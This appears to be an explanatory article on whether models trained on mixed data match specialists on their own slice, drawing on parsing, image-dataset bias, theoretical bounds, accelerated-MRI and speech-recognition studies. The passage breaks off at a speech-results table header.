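# Narrow and wide training distributions: can a model trained on diverse data match a specialist on the specialist's own data?

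## What are narrow and wide training?

A hospital that wants a neural network to reconstruct magnetic resonance (MRI) images can train one model on knee scans and another on brain scans, or train a single model on both. The first option is an example of narrow training, and the second is an example of wide training. Lin and Heckel (2024) compared these options in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, and developers of speech recognisers and language models face similar choices. A joint model has more data to learn from, but it also has more to learn and may end up worse on knees than a model trained only on knees. Whether it does depends partly on what the experimenter holds equal in the comparison.

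### Terms

A *distribution* fixes which inputs turn up and how often. A *slice* is one identifiable part of all the inputs a model could meet, such as one anatomy, one language or one subject. A *mixture* is a training distribution made of several slices, each with a stated share. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write it as a weighted sum:

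P = k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … + kₙPₙ

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of slice i, and the shares kᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. A *narrow model*, or specialist, trains on one slice, so that slice's share is 1 and the rest are 0. A *wide model*, or generalist, trains on a mixture that includes the specialist's slice.

The *training set* holds the examples a model learns from, and the *test set* holds new examples for measuring how well it learned. The *loss* measures how wrong the model's outputs are, so lower is better. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the training set. For a wide model, each slice counts toward that average in proportion to its share of the mixture. If knees make up 1% of the mixture, errors on knees carry 1% of the weight.

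A model's *capacity* is the limit on how much a model of its size can represent or store. When capacity runs short, slices compete for it, and training on brains may worsen performance on knees, which is called *interference*. What a model learns from brains may also improve its performance on knees, which is called *transfer*. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, usually on less data of a narrower kind, so the same model can be trained on wide data first and narrow data afterward.

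A test is *in-distribution* when its inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, and *out-of-distribution* when they do not. The label belongs to the pair of model and test. A brain scan is out-of-distribution for the knee model and in-distribution for the joint model. (Researchers also speak of *effective robustness*, meaning out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts.)

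### The train-by-test table

With two slices, A and B, there are three models to train and two tests to give each of them.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A only | narrow model, own slice | narrow model, out-of-distribution |
| B only | narrow model, out-of-distribution | narrow model, own slice |
| A and B | wide model | wide model |

The *gap on the slice* is the narrow model's score minus the wide model's score, both on new examples from the slice. For slice A, it is the top entry of the first column minus the bottom one. If the score is a loss, the gap is instead the wide model's loss minus the narrow model's, so a positive gap always means that the narrow model does better on the slice.

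A drop in score along a row may mean only that the second test is harder, whereas comparisons down a column keep the test fixed. An old result from parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, allows both kinds of comparison. *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (McClosky, Charniak and Johnson, 2006) reprints the figures from *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance* (Gildea, 2001), which used sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from the Brown corpus, a collection of mixed genres whose annotated part is mostly fiction. Scores are out of 100.

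| Trained on | Tested on *Journal* | Tested on Brown |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal* only | 86.4 | 80.6 |
| Brown only | – | 84.0 |
| Both | – | 84.3 |

In the first row, the *Journal* parser scores 5.8 points lower on Brown than on the *Journal*. The wrong training data accounts for 3.4 of those points, since even the parser trained on Brown reaches only 84.0 there. The remaining 2.4 have some other cause, perhaps harder text or Brown's smaller training set. The gap on Brown is 84.0 minus 84.3, or −0.3, so the wide parser scored very slightly higher than the Brown parser.

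### What "the same data" can mean

Gildea trained the wide parser on both the Brown training data and the *Journal* sentences. This is one of several ways to make a comparison fair. Suppose that 10,000 examples from the slice are available and the slice makes up a tenth of the mixture.

| Comparison | Narrow model | Wide model, from the slice | Wide model, from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched slice data | 10,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
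| Matched total data | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

*Matched slice data* suits a hospital that already has knee scans and wants to know whether adding brain scans from elsewhere would help or harm. *Matched total data* suits a hospital that can collect 10,000 scans and must decide which kinds to collect. In this second comparison, the wide model gets only a tenth as many slice examples as the narrow model. A tie would therefore be impressive, and a loss for the wide model would be weak evidence of interference, because having fewer slice examples could alone explain the loss.

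In a *matched compute* comparison, both models get the same amount of calculation. If they are the same size, each is trained on roughly the same number of examples, counting repeats. For example, a narrow model that makes ten passes over 10,000 examples gets 100,000 presentations. A wide model with 100,000 examples uses the same compute in one pass, so each slice example appears once instead of ten times. Giving the wide model ten passes too would take ten times the compute. An experimenter can therefore match both the slice data and the compute only by letting the number of repetitions differ.

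A single experiment shows how much the choice of matching can change the verdict. *The Domain Dependence of Parsing* (Sekine, 1997) derived grammars from eight genres of the Brown corpus, using about 24 text samples of some 2,000 words for each grammar. One grammar came from a single genre and another from all eight, with three samples of each, so total data was matched and the slice share was one eighth. The all-genre grammar was not the best on any of the eight test genres.

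Sekine then enlarged the mixtures. On press reports, a grammar from mixed non-fiction matched the 24-sample press grammar once it had 92 samples, 23 of them press reports. So the gap closed when the two grammars had nearly equal slice data, and the other 69 samples neither helped nor hurt. On romance fiction, a grammar from mixed fiction genres needed less than twice the text to match the romance grammar. If a quarter of that mixture was romance, as a quarter of the non-fiction was press, then at most a dozen romance samples plus some related fiction were as useful as 24 romance samples. That looks like transfer between similar slices.

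"Trained on both" also doesn't specify how much of the training each source gets. The fastMRI collection that Lin and Heckel used contains about 42,000 knee images and 100,000 brain images. *Natural* shares follow those counts and give knees 30% of the training, while *uniform* shares give each anatomy half. In 142,000 image presentations, uniform shares would repeat each knee image 1.7 times on average and leave about 29,000 brain images unused. As Chen and colleagues note, natural shares minimize the repetition of the most-repeated source for a given budget. Many developers of multilingual models choose shares in between by raising each natural share to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. T = 1 gives natural shares, and a very large T gives nearly uniform ones. mT5 used T = 3.33, which would give knees about 44%.

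### The table in image recognition

Vision researchers still cite the version of the table in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). Torralba and Efros complained that virtually nobody trained a recogniser on one image collection and tested it on another, though they later acknowledged a few published exceptions on their project page. They took six collections then in use (SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC), all of which had labelled cars and people. For each collection, they trained standard classifiers of the day to identify images containing a car, using 500 positive and 2,000 negative examples each time, and tested each classifier on all six. They did the same for people, and again for the harder task of locating the object within the image.

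On car classification, the average score was 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. The scores are average precision, where 100 means a perfect ranking of the test images. Both averages weight the same six tests equally, so differences in test difficulty cancel out. The drops that the paper lists for single collections compare different tests, so they also reflect differences in difficulty. Caltech-101's classifier fell from 96.9 on its own collection to 26.7 on the others, while the PASCAL classifier for people scored higher on other collections than on its own (27.1 against 20.7), mainly because Caltech-101 and MSRC have easy images. Even on the same test, the classifier trained on that test's collection did not always score highest. On PASCAL's car test, the ImageNet classifier scored 36.0 and PASCAL's own scored 35.2.

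The table compares only specialists, so it shows how much worse they do on other collections but doesn't measure the gap between a wide model and a specialist on the slice. The closest measurement in the paper is an estimate of how many home examples one outside example is worth. Performance rises with the number of training examples from either source, but it is lower for the same number of outside examples. If n home examples and n/α outside examples give the same score, then one outside example is worth α home examples. A LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars, so replacing PASCAL's 1,250 training cars would take about 4,800 from LabelMe. A PASCAL car was worth 0.50 LabelMe cars. Between different collections, an outside example was always worth less than one home example, and in several cases it was worth nothing. Torralba and Efros saw no theoretical reason for this and blamed the way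 people had gathered the images: which scenes they chose, how photographers framed them, how labellers defined a category, and what the collection offered as examples of "not a car".

Wide training can still help when the value is below 1. The same paper reports in a footnote that outside examples added to *all* the home data soon settled at about the same value, so for most pairs they still provided some benefit. The paper also warns in its main text that data with the wrong biases makes a classifier less effective. This is consistent with the footnote if "less effective" means less effective than with the same number of home examples, though the paper does not say so explicitly.

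*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the exercise with six much larger collections, most of them gathered from the web for general-purpose training, and added the missing row for a model trained on all six. Since the collections share no common labels, the network was instead trained to recognise two altered versions of the same picture among many other pictures. The combined model took a sixth of its images from each collection, so it trained on the same total number of images as each specialist. The figures are losses, and the gaps are the differences between them.

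| Test images | Own-collection model | Combined model | Gap on the slice | Best model from another single collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.761 | 1.940 | 0.179 | 1.941 (ImageNet) |
| CC | 1.759 | 1.841 | 0.082 | 1.891 (DataComp) |
| DataComp | 1.772 | 1.822 | 0.050 | 1.787 (LAION) |
| WIT | 1.742 | 1.915 | 0.173 | 2.012 (CC) |
| LAION | 1.779 | 1.847 | 0.068 | 1.801 (DataComp) |
| ImageNet | 1.742 | 1.860 | 0.118 | 1.970 (CC) |

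In all six tests, the specialist did best on its own collection, but the combined model had the best average (1.871, against 1.912 for the best single collection). On DataComp and LAION, the combined model also did worse than a model trained on a different single collection. Those two collections both come from the Common Crawl archive of web pages and were filtered similarly, so a model trained on one is nearly a specialist in the other.

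Each specialist trained on six times as many images from its own collection as the combined model did, so these gaps may come from the combined model having less of that data rather than from interference by the other collections. Separating the two would require a combined model trained on the full set from every collection, which Liu and He did not report. The size of the gap also depends on the task. When the networks filled in hidden patches of images instead, the combined model's loss was within 0.003 of the specialist's on every test (on losses of 0.3 to 0.4) and matched it to three decimals on DataComp.

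It is also unclear what sets these collections apart. Liu and He trained a network to identify which of three collections a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with an average of 45.4% for human volunteers and 33.3% for guessing. They took this as a sign of real differences in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of this accuracy to image resolution, which leaves traces even after every picture has been resized to the same dimensions. They gave three such classifiers 1,000 computer-generated textures, each 100 pixels square with nothing recognisable in it. The classifiers assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp, where that size is common. Grouping real pictures by content alone matched the collections only 46.95% of the time.

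Grouping is a crude test, though. A simple classifier trained on the same content features reached 66.9%, and Liu and He still got 68.4% after shrinking every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, so some difference in content probably remains. The size of that difference matters for the gap on the slice, because a specialist can also lower its loss on its own data by fitting the way its collection was resized and compressed. That part of its lead would disappear on pictures of the same things from another source.

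## When should breadth cost accuracy in theory?

Either extra data or interference in the combined model could explain why Liu and He's specialists did better. A worked example can separate these causes by assuming unlimited data. Any remaining gap must then come from the slices or the form of the model.

### Two slices and one multiplier

Suppose that a sensor measures a quantity x, which averages zero and has variance v. Each observation is x plus random noise with variance 1. A very simple model estimates x by multiplying the observation by a fixed number c, and its average squared error is

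(1 − c)²v + c²

The first term comes from the part of the signal that the multiplication removes, and the second from the noise that it leaves. The error is lowest at c = v/(1 + v), and the minimum error is also v/(1 + v).

In slice A, the quantity varies little (v = 0.25), so most of the variation in the observations is noise and the best multiplier is 0.2. In slice B, the quantity varies a lot (v = 4) and the best multiplier is 0.8. An equal mixture of the two has an average variance of 2.125, so a model fitted to the mixture uses a multiplier of c = 0.68.

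| Trained on | Multiplier | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.2 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| B only | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.68 | 0.488 | 0.872 |
| A and B, with a slice label | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The gap is 0.288 on A and 0.072 on B, and more data would not shrink either one. On A, the wide model does worse than a model that always answers zero, whose error would be 0.25. The compromise value of c is closer to B's best value than to A's, because moving c a distance t from a slice's best value adds (1 + v)t² to the error, which is four times as much on B as on A.

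The model in the last row receives a label with each observation and stores two multipliers, and it matches both specialists. The slices are the same as in the third row, so the interference there came from fitting both slices with a model that had to treat them alike.

Lin and Heckel give a similar example, in which the two slices differ in the amount of noise instead of the amount of signal. The signals lie in a subspace, meaning that they vary in only some of the directions in which an observation can vary. The best linear estimator for the two slices together is again worse on each slice than that slice's specialist. However, a non-linear estimator can match both specialists without any label. For instance, it can estimate the noise level from the average size of the observation in the directions outside the subspace, which contain only noise, and choose its multiplier accordingly.

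This difference matters in MRI. Lin and Heckel note that ℓ1-regularized least squares, an older reconstruction method, needs separate tuning for each kind of scan, whereas their neural networks, which are non-linear, lost essentially no accuracy from joint training.

### What zero cost requires

A wide model doesn't need to identify the slice an input came from if the right answer is the same in every slice. A photograph of a car, for example, shows a car whichever collection it came from. In the sensor example, however, the right estimate for an observation of 2 is 0.4 in slice A and 1.6 in slice B, so the model has to identify the slice, either from a label or from the input itself.

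An input can be weak or strong evidence of which slice it came from. If the signal and noise both follow normal distributions, observations have a variance of 1.25 in A and 5 in B, so a large observation probably comes from B. But a single observation is such weak evidence that even the best possible estimator of any form would only reduce the average gap from 0.18 to about 0.13. With 100 observations from the same slice, the average of their squares would usually be within 0.2 of 1.25 for A, or within 0.7 of 5 for B, and a model would almost never confuse the two. An image gives a model thousands of pixels at once, which is one reason to expect that image models can often do without a label.

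The model also needs enough capacity, because a label would be useless to a model with room for only one multiplier. But a shortage of capacity can add little error if some slices are similar. For example, a third slice C with v = 3 would have a best multiplier of 0.75. If the three slices had equal shares, a model with room for two multipliers could keep 0.2 for A and use 0.778 for both B and C, which would add only about 0.003 to the error on each of B and C. If A had to share a multiplier with B or C instead, the average added error over the three slices would be more than fifty times as high.

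Statisticians studied a version of this problem, called *covariate shift*, long before modern neural networks. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. A central distinction in the standard reference, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), is between *correctly specified* models, where some setting of the parameters gives the right answer for every input, and *misspecified* models, where no setting does.

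Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for why covariate shift does no lasting harm to a correctly specified model. Suppose the model assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and one parameter setting gives the true probabilities. That setting minimizes expected loss on each input, so it also minimizes the average over any distribution of inputs, including every slice and every mixture. With enough data, training on any slice or mixture therefore leads to the same answers, provided the training inputs determine the parameters.

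The sensor example fits this account if the input includes both the observation and its slice label. The right answer for each input is then fixed, and changing the shares of A and B changes only how often each input occurs. The model with two multipliers is correctly specified, so it learns 0.2 and 0.8 whether A makes up 10% or 90% of the mixture. The model with one multiplier is misspecified, and its best value of c depends on the mixture. That value is 0.78 when A makes up 10%, 0.68 at 50% and 0.38 at 90%.

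Shimodaira's remedy for a misspecified model is to weight each training example by how much more common its input is in the test data than in the training data. If the test contains only slice A and the training data is an equal mixture, examples from A get a weight of 2 and examples from B get a weight of 0. This turns wide training back into narrow training, because it discards the data from B and sacrifices accuracy there to fit A. Shimodaira therefore also considered milder weights, which leave some mismatch but make the estimates more stable. Ben-David et al. (2010) warn that weighting examples to match the test inputs can greatly increase the error.

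### Perfect and nearly perfect generalists

A model's *excess loss* on a slice is its loss there minus the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on that slice. If slice i has share wᵢ and the wide model's excess loss on it is eᵢ, the average excess loss over the mixture is

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

None of the terms can be negative, so if e is zero, every slice with a positive share has an excess loss of zero. A specialist can't go below the lowest possible loss on its slice, so a perfect generalist does at least as well as every specialist.

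*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a version of this for language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text from the preceding text, called the context. Each task is a different distribution of contexts. The correct probabilities for the next piece depend on the context and the state of the world, but not on the task, so the condition about right answers holds by construction. The theorem is stated for equal shares, but the argument above works for any positive shares.

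According to Dalla Riva, a model has enough capacity for zero excess loss only if it can distinguish any two states of the world that lead to different predictions in some training context. Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions required but never reduce it. If no model of a given kind can make all the distinctions the mixture requires, every model of that kind has some excess loss on the mixture. This argument concerns the lowest loss a model could reach, and Dalla Riva points out that the theorem does not establish that ordinary training would find a model that reaches it.

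A real model has at least a little excess loss, and then the guarantee is much weaker. Since the other terms cannot be negative, wᵢeᵢ can be at most e, and therefore

eᵢ ≤ e/wᵢ

If a model's excess loss averages 0.01 over the whole mixture, its excess loss can be at most 0.02 on a slice that makes up half the mixture, but as high as 1 on a slice that makes up 1%.

The sensor example comes very close to this limit. If A makes up 1% of the mixture, the model with one multiplier uses c = 0.798. Its average excess loss is only 0.0045, on a total loss of about 0.80, but its excess loss on A is 0.448, just below the limit of 0.449. Its error on A is 0.648, more than three times the specialist's.

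Excess loss also depends on the baseline. In the version without labels, the best possible estimator has no excess loss when measured against the lowest achievable loss on the unlabelled mixture. Its loss is still about 0.13 higher on average than the specialists', because each specialist handles a single, known slice. Showing that a model's average loss can't be improved therefore doesn't show that it matches the specialists. That requires comparing its loss on each slice with the best achievable loss on that slice.

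The average barely reflects errors on a rare slice, and there is reason to expect more errors there. Dalla Riva analyses an objective that adds a complexity penalty to the loss. Under this objective, a distinction between two groups of states is worth keeping only if it improves the average prediction by more than it adds to the penalty. If a distinction helps only in a slice with share w, its improvement to the average is w times its improvement within the slice. A specialist trained on that slice could therefore keep a distinction that a wide model with the same penalty would drop.

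He tested the rule on translations of Dante's *Commedia* into several languages and on versions of the *Communist Manifesto*, treating each language as a state. As he raised the penalty, the best solution merged more languages. The rule predicted every merger for the *Commedia* and all but one step for the *Manifesto*. These were exact calculations on small cases, and Dalla Riva does not claim that ordinary training minimizes this penalized objective. Still, the factor of w appears in any training on an average loss, so a model with limited capacity has less to gain from improving on a rare slice.

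### Limited data

So far the specialists have had as much data as they needed. Suppose instead that the specialist for B must learn its multiplier from n pairs of observations and true values. If the signal and noise are normally distributed, its expected excess loss is 0.8/(n − 2) for n above 2. A model trained on unlimited data from slice C has a multiplier of 0.75 and an excess loss of 0.0125 on B. The specialist needs 66 examples to match this. With 20 examples, its expected excess loss is 0.044, more than three times that of the model trained on C, which never trained on B.

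Data from A does not help in the same way. A model with A's multiplier of 0.2 has an excess loss of 1.8 on B, and a specialist with only three examples does better on average. So whether outside data helps depends on how different the other slice is and how much data the specialist has.

Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, put this trade-off into a general bound for yes-or-no classification. There are m training examples, of which a fraction β come from the slice of interest (the "target") and the rest from elsewhere (the "source"). Training minimizes α times the error on the slice examples plus 1 − α times the error on the others. With high probability, and leaving out a term for estimating D from samples, the error of the resulting model on the slice is at most

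ε* + K √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) √(d/m) + 2(1 − α)(D/2 + λ)

Here ε* is the lowest error that any model of the chosen kind could reach on the slice. No amount of data reduces it, but a more flexible kind of model may.

The middle term accounts for the error from learning from a finite sample. It grows with the VC dimension d and shrinks as the number of examples m grows. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models of this kind can label in every possible way, and K stands for constants and slowly growing logarithmic factors. The first square root is smaller when the weighting uses the data more efficiently. It reaches its minimum of 1 when α = β, which weights every example equally. If α = 1, training ignores the outside examples and the middle term becomes K√(d/(βm)), as it would be for a specialist with βm examples.

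The last term accounts for the error from learning on the wrong distribution. D measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are for this kind of model. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of such models, between how often the pair disagrees on the slice and how often it disagrees elsewhere. Ben-David et al. use this measure partly because finite samples are enough to estimate it, which isn't true in general of more familiar distances between distributions. The other quantity, λ, is the lowest total error that one model can reach on the two distributions together. It is large if the slices require conflicting answers or if no model of this kind has the capacity for both. The corresponding figure for the sensor with one multiplier is 0.488 + 0.872 = 1.36, compared with 1.00 for two specialists.

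The bound gives different verdicts on the two comparisons introduced earlier, in which the slice makes up a tenth of the mixture.

| Comparison | Narrow model's sampling term | Wide model's sampling term | Wide model's mismatch term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched slice data | K√(d/10,000) | K√(d/100,000) | 1.8(D/2 + λ) |
| Matched total data | K√(d/10,000) | K√(d/10,000) | 1.8(D/2 + λ) |

With matched slice data, the extra 90,000 examples make the wide model's sampling term about 3.2 times smaller, which may or may not make up for the mismatch. A developer can also choose α. As Ben-David et al. point out, the best choice gives a bound at least as tight as those from training on the slice alone or weighting the two errors equally. Working through the formula shows that outside data deserves weight only while the specialist's sampling term is larger than D + 2λ. Once the slice has enough data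 to bring that term below D + 2λ, the best α is 1.

When both models train on the same total amount of data, the wide model's sampling term is no smaller than the narrow model's, and its bound also includes the mismatch term. The wide model's bound therefore cannot be lower than the narrow model's.

Both verdicts concern guarantees, and a model can do far better than its guarantee. For large neural networks, d is so large that the bound often exceeds an error of 100% and guarantees nothing, but its structure is still useful. A simpler bound in the slides of Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, covers training with no examples from the slice. It splits the mismatch into one term for differences in how often inputs occur and another for differences in their right answers. Only differences in the right answers make slices conflict directly. Differences in input frequency also raise the bound, even though,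 as the covariate shift argument showed, they need not make a correctly specified model less accurate in the end.

### When other data beats data from the slice

The bound assumes that an example from outside the slice is at most as useful as one from inside it. But some examples are more useful than others, and the most useful ones may lie outside the slice.

The sensor can illustrate this too if the task is reversed, so that an engineer predicts the sensor's reading from the true quantity, x. The reading is θx plus noise with variance 1. The slices no longer conflict, because θ is unknown but the same in both. If x is normally distributed, a model that estimates θ from n examples of slice A has an expected excess loss of 1/(n − 2) on A. With n examples of slice B instead, the expected excess loss on A is 1/(16(n − 2)), because x varies more in B and the effect of θ is easier to distinguish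 from the noise. One B example is therefore worth about 16 A examples for predictions on A, whereas Torralba and Efros found that an outside image was always worth less than one image from the home collection.

González and Abu-Mostafa proposed in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones* (2015) that a given test distribution has a "dual distribution", and that training on the dual gives a lower test error than training on the test distribution itself. This account follows the summary in *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (2020).

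Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated when this happens for kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from the answers of the training examples, according to how similar each one is to the new input. Very wide neural networks behave the same way under certain conditions. Their formula for the average test error takes the error when the training and test distributions match and adds a correction for the mismatch. This correction can be negative, which means a mismatch can lower the error.

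A negative correction doesn't show that mismatched training is better, because it compares two tests of the same model and the second may be easier. In another experiment, Canatar and colleagues kept the test fixed and adjusted the training distribution. The task was telling handwritten 8s from handwritten 9s, with every image equally likely in the test. They used their formula to find the training distribution with the lowest expected error for 30 training examples. This distribution favoured typical-looking digits near the centre of each class, and it gave a lower error than sampling all the images equally. The formula also agreed closely with experiments on real neural networks.

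The advantage depended on the amount of data. A training distribution chosen for a small sample could do worse than others when the sample was larger, and the best distributions became more even as the sample grew. This makes sense, since a model can quickly learn the main difference between an 8 and a 9 from a few typical digits, but those digits leave out the odd cases that a larger sample could cover.

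In a second example from the same paper, training on a narrower distribution gives lower error on a broader test when data is scarce. The right answer depended on 60 of 120 input directions, but about 99.5% of its strength lay in 40 of them. Canatar and colleagues compared training inputs that varied in only those 40 directions with training inputs that varied in all 60, while the test inputs varied in all 120. With 30 examples, their formula gives an error of about 0.25 for the narrower inputs and 0.50 for the broader ones, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With many more than 60 examples, the error is near zero for the broader inputs but never gets below about 0.005 for the narrower ones.

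Canatar and colleagues note that their method requires knowing the test distribution in advance, that their derivation is not fully rigorous, and that it applies to neural networks only when they behave like kernel regression. A developer could not simply use the method to choose training data for an unfamiliar slice.

Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, objects that the earlier work kept the learning method fixed, so the advantage of mismatched data could reflect a poor choice of method for the matched data. He proves that mismatched training can still do better when each training distribution gets the best learning method that runs in a reasonable time, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them, although nobody has proved that they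 exist.

The proof uses a family of functions, each with its own secret key. Anyone who knows the key can compute the function easily, but without it no efficient method can predict the function's answers from examples at ordinary inputs much better than by guessing. Pérez-Guijarro then changes each function's answers at n special inputs so that those answers together reveal the key. The test draws uniformly at random from all 2ⁿ inputs, so a training set drawn the same way will almost never include a special input. With n = 100, the chance is less than one in 10²⁸ per example. A learner that trains only on the special inputs recovers the key and can then predict every answer in the test.

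The result depends on limited computing time, because with unlimited time a learner could work out the function from a manageable number of ordinary examples. It also requires some examples to reveal far more about the function than others, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether this is true of natural problems. The proof shows that matching the test distribution is not always best, but it doesn't show how often a developer would meet an exception.

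Evidence from chemistry suggests that matching the training data to the test data is usually the better guide there. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026) examines models that predict the energies and forces of atoms, and compares ways of choosing a fixed amount of training data. The further the chemistry of the training set was from that of the test set, the higher the loss tended to be relative to random sampling. The rank correlation between this distance and the relative loss was between 0.68 and 0.89 in all six combinations of model design and test, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. Some selections beat random sampling, which they could do by bringing the training data closer to the test data.

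## Where does the wide model match the narrow one on its own data?

Lin and Heckel trained models for accelerated MRI on knee scans, on brain scans, and on both together. An MRI scanner builds an image from many measurements, and taking them all is slow. Accelerated MRI skips most of the measurements and uses a program to reconstruct the image from the rest. Lin and Heckel took complete scans from the fastMRI dataset, discarded three quarters of the measurements, and trained networks to recover the image that the complete set gives.

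### Knees, brains and magnets

They did this for three pairs of slices: knees and brains, two contrasts of knee image from the same three scanners, and scans from 3-tesla magnets and 1.5-tesla magnets, which give a noisier signal. Each combination of contrast and scanner contributed about 2,048 training images, for a total of roughly 12,000 knee images and 20,000 brain images. For each pair, they trained one network on each slice and another on both, so the joint network had the same data from each slice as the network trained on that slice alone. Every network made 60 passes over its training set, so the joint network also got more compute.

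They repeated the comparison with three architectures. Two of them, the U-net and the vision transformer, start from a rough reconstruction and clean it up. The U-net is a convolutional network, while the vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The third, the VarNet, works from the scanner's raw measurements and was among the most accurate designs available. In every pair and with every architecture, the joint network did essentially as well on each slice as the specialist for that slice.

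The joint network might have matched the specialists only because it was trained on more images. To check this, Lin and Heckel also trained on a random half of each combined set, which is roughly as much data as each specialist had. In the anatomy comparison, that half included about 6,000 knee images, against 12,000 for the knee specialist, and the scores were still nearly the same.

This is good evidence against interference, but it doesn't show that training on brain images helps with knees. There was already enough data that adding more images improved results only slightly, so halving the number of knee images should have made little difference to performance, whatever replaced them. Lin and Heckel also tried smaller training sets and a small U-net with 757,000 parameters, and the joint network again did at least as well as the specialists.

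They also made one slice about ten times smaller than the other. The rare slice was then one eleventh of the data, so its excess loss could in principle have been eleven times the average, but the joint U-net's scores on both slices stayed comparable to the specialists'.

A related experiment shows roughly how small the gaps are. Its slices were knee scans with different fractions of the measurements kept. The score is structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 when the reconstruction is identical to the reference image.

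| Measurements kept | Specialist | Joint U-net | Gap on the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.001 |
| 1/4 | 0.903 | 0.902 | 0.001 |
| 1/8 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.001 |
| 1/16 | 0.828 | 0.829 | −0.001 |

When Lin and Heckel ran the older ℓ1-regularized method on each of two kinds of knee scan with the setting that suited the other, its score dropped by 0.004 on one kind and 0.007 on the other. The joint network's losses are several times smaller, though the comparison is rough because the ℓ1 figures come from a different version of the knee data.

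### Thirteen datasets in one model

Lin and Heckel then assembled 17 datasets from different scanners, body parts and viewing angles. They trained on 13 of them, about 413,000 images, and kept the other four for out-of-distribution tests. The table shows the VarNet's LPIPS scores. LPIPS measures how far a reconstruction is from the reference in the features of a pretrained image network, so lower is better. It matches radiologists' ratings more closely than SSIM does.

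| Trained on | fastMRI knees | fastMRI brains | CC-359 | Stanford 2D | NYU | M4Raw GRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastMRI knees | 0.209 | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.344 |
| fastMRI brains | 0.246 | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 0.223 | 0.273 |
| 13 datasets | 0.210 | 0.206 | 0.173 | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.269 |
| The test's own dataset | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.161 | 0.226 | 0.193 | 0.219 |

The first two columns of scores show that, with matched slice data, the gap on the slice was 0.001 for knees and zero for brains. For the other two architectures, neither specialist led by more than 0.001. The only sign of a loss was on a separate measure of visible artefacts, where the wide U-net scored about 4% worse than the specialist on knees and 8% worse on brains, while the wide VarNet did not score worse.

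The wide model beat both fastMRI specialists on the four unfamiliar datasets, but by very different margins. On CC-359, it closed almost 90% of the gap between the better specialist and a model trained on CC-359. On M4Raw GRE, which comes from a 0.3-tesla scanner, it closed less than 10% of the gap, even though its training data included other types of images from the same kind of scanner.

Some of this advantage could come from the size of the pool, since 413,000 images is far more than either specialist had. Lin and Heckel separated breadth from general quality somewhat better in an experiment within fastMRI. They trained on several subsets of the data and tested on another, for example training on six kinds of knee scan and testing on brains. Their baseline was the single training subset that gave the best test result. They varied the architecture, the amount of data and the length of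 training to get models of many qualities from each training set. At the same in-distribution score, models trained on the varied data did better out-of-distribution, so they had greater effective robustness. They still usually fell short of models whose training data included the test subset.

A likely reason is that varied training data more often contains something close to the test image. Lin and Heckel measured how similar each test image was to its nearest training image, and found that test sets with closer neighbours got better reconstructions. Similarity may also explain why a model sometimes needs no training examples of the kind of image it is tested on. Networks trained only on brain scans without abnormalities reconstructed lesions and other pathologies as accurately as networks whose training data also included 2,500 images of them. For small pathologies, the VarNet's average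 SSIM was about 0.948 with or without those images.

Training length affected scores outside the slice more than scores on it. Lin and Heckel trained a U-net on one type of brain image and tested it on knee images throughout training. Both scores rose for about 15 passes over the data. After that, the brain score kept rising slowly while the knee score fell sharply. They call this *distributional overfitting*, unlike ordinary overfitting, in which the in-distribution score falls too. It also happened with the VarNet and the vision transformer, and changing the training algorithm did not prevent it.

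Two networks can therefore perform almost equally well on their own slice and very differently on other data because one trained for longer. For this reason, Lin and Heckel stopped training the U-net and the vision transformer on the pool after 24 of 40 planned passes. Fine-tuning the wide models on one of the four unfamiliar datasets had a similar side effect. Performance improved on that dataset but worsened on the other datasets.

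### English speech

Speech researchers had found much the same several years earlier. Most speech recognisers then served a single application, such as voice search, and did badly on anything else. For *Toward domain-invariant speech recognition via large scale training*, Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018) pooled about 162,000 hours of English speech from Google's services, about 70% of it from YouTube videos. They believed this was the largest collection used to train one model.

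They trained one network on the whole pool and three specialists on parts of it: one on voice search and dictation together, one on call-centre recordings, and one on YouTube. All four networks turned audio into speech sounds and used the same separate language model to choose the words. The wide model's training data included all of the specialists' data, so it and each specialist had the same data from that specialist's domain. The table gives word error rates, the number of mistakes per 100 words.

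| Test | Hours from this slice | Specialist | Wide model | Gap on the slice |
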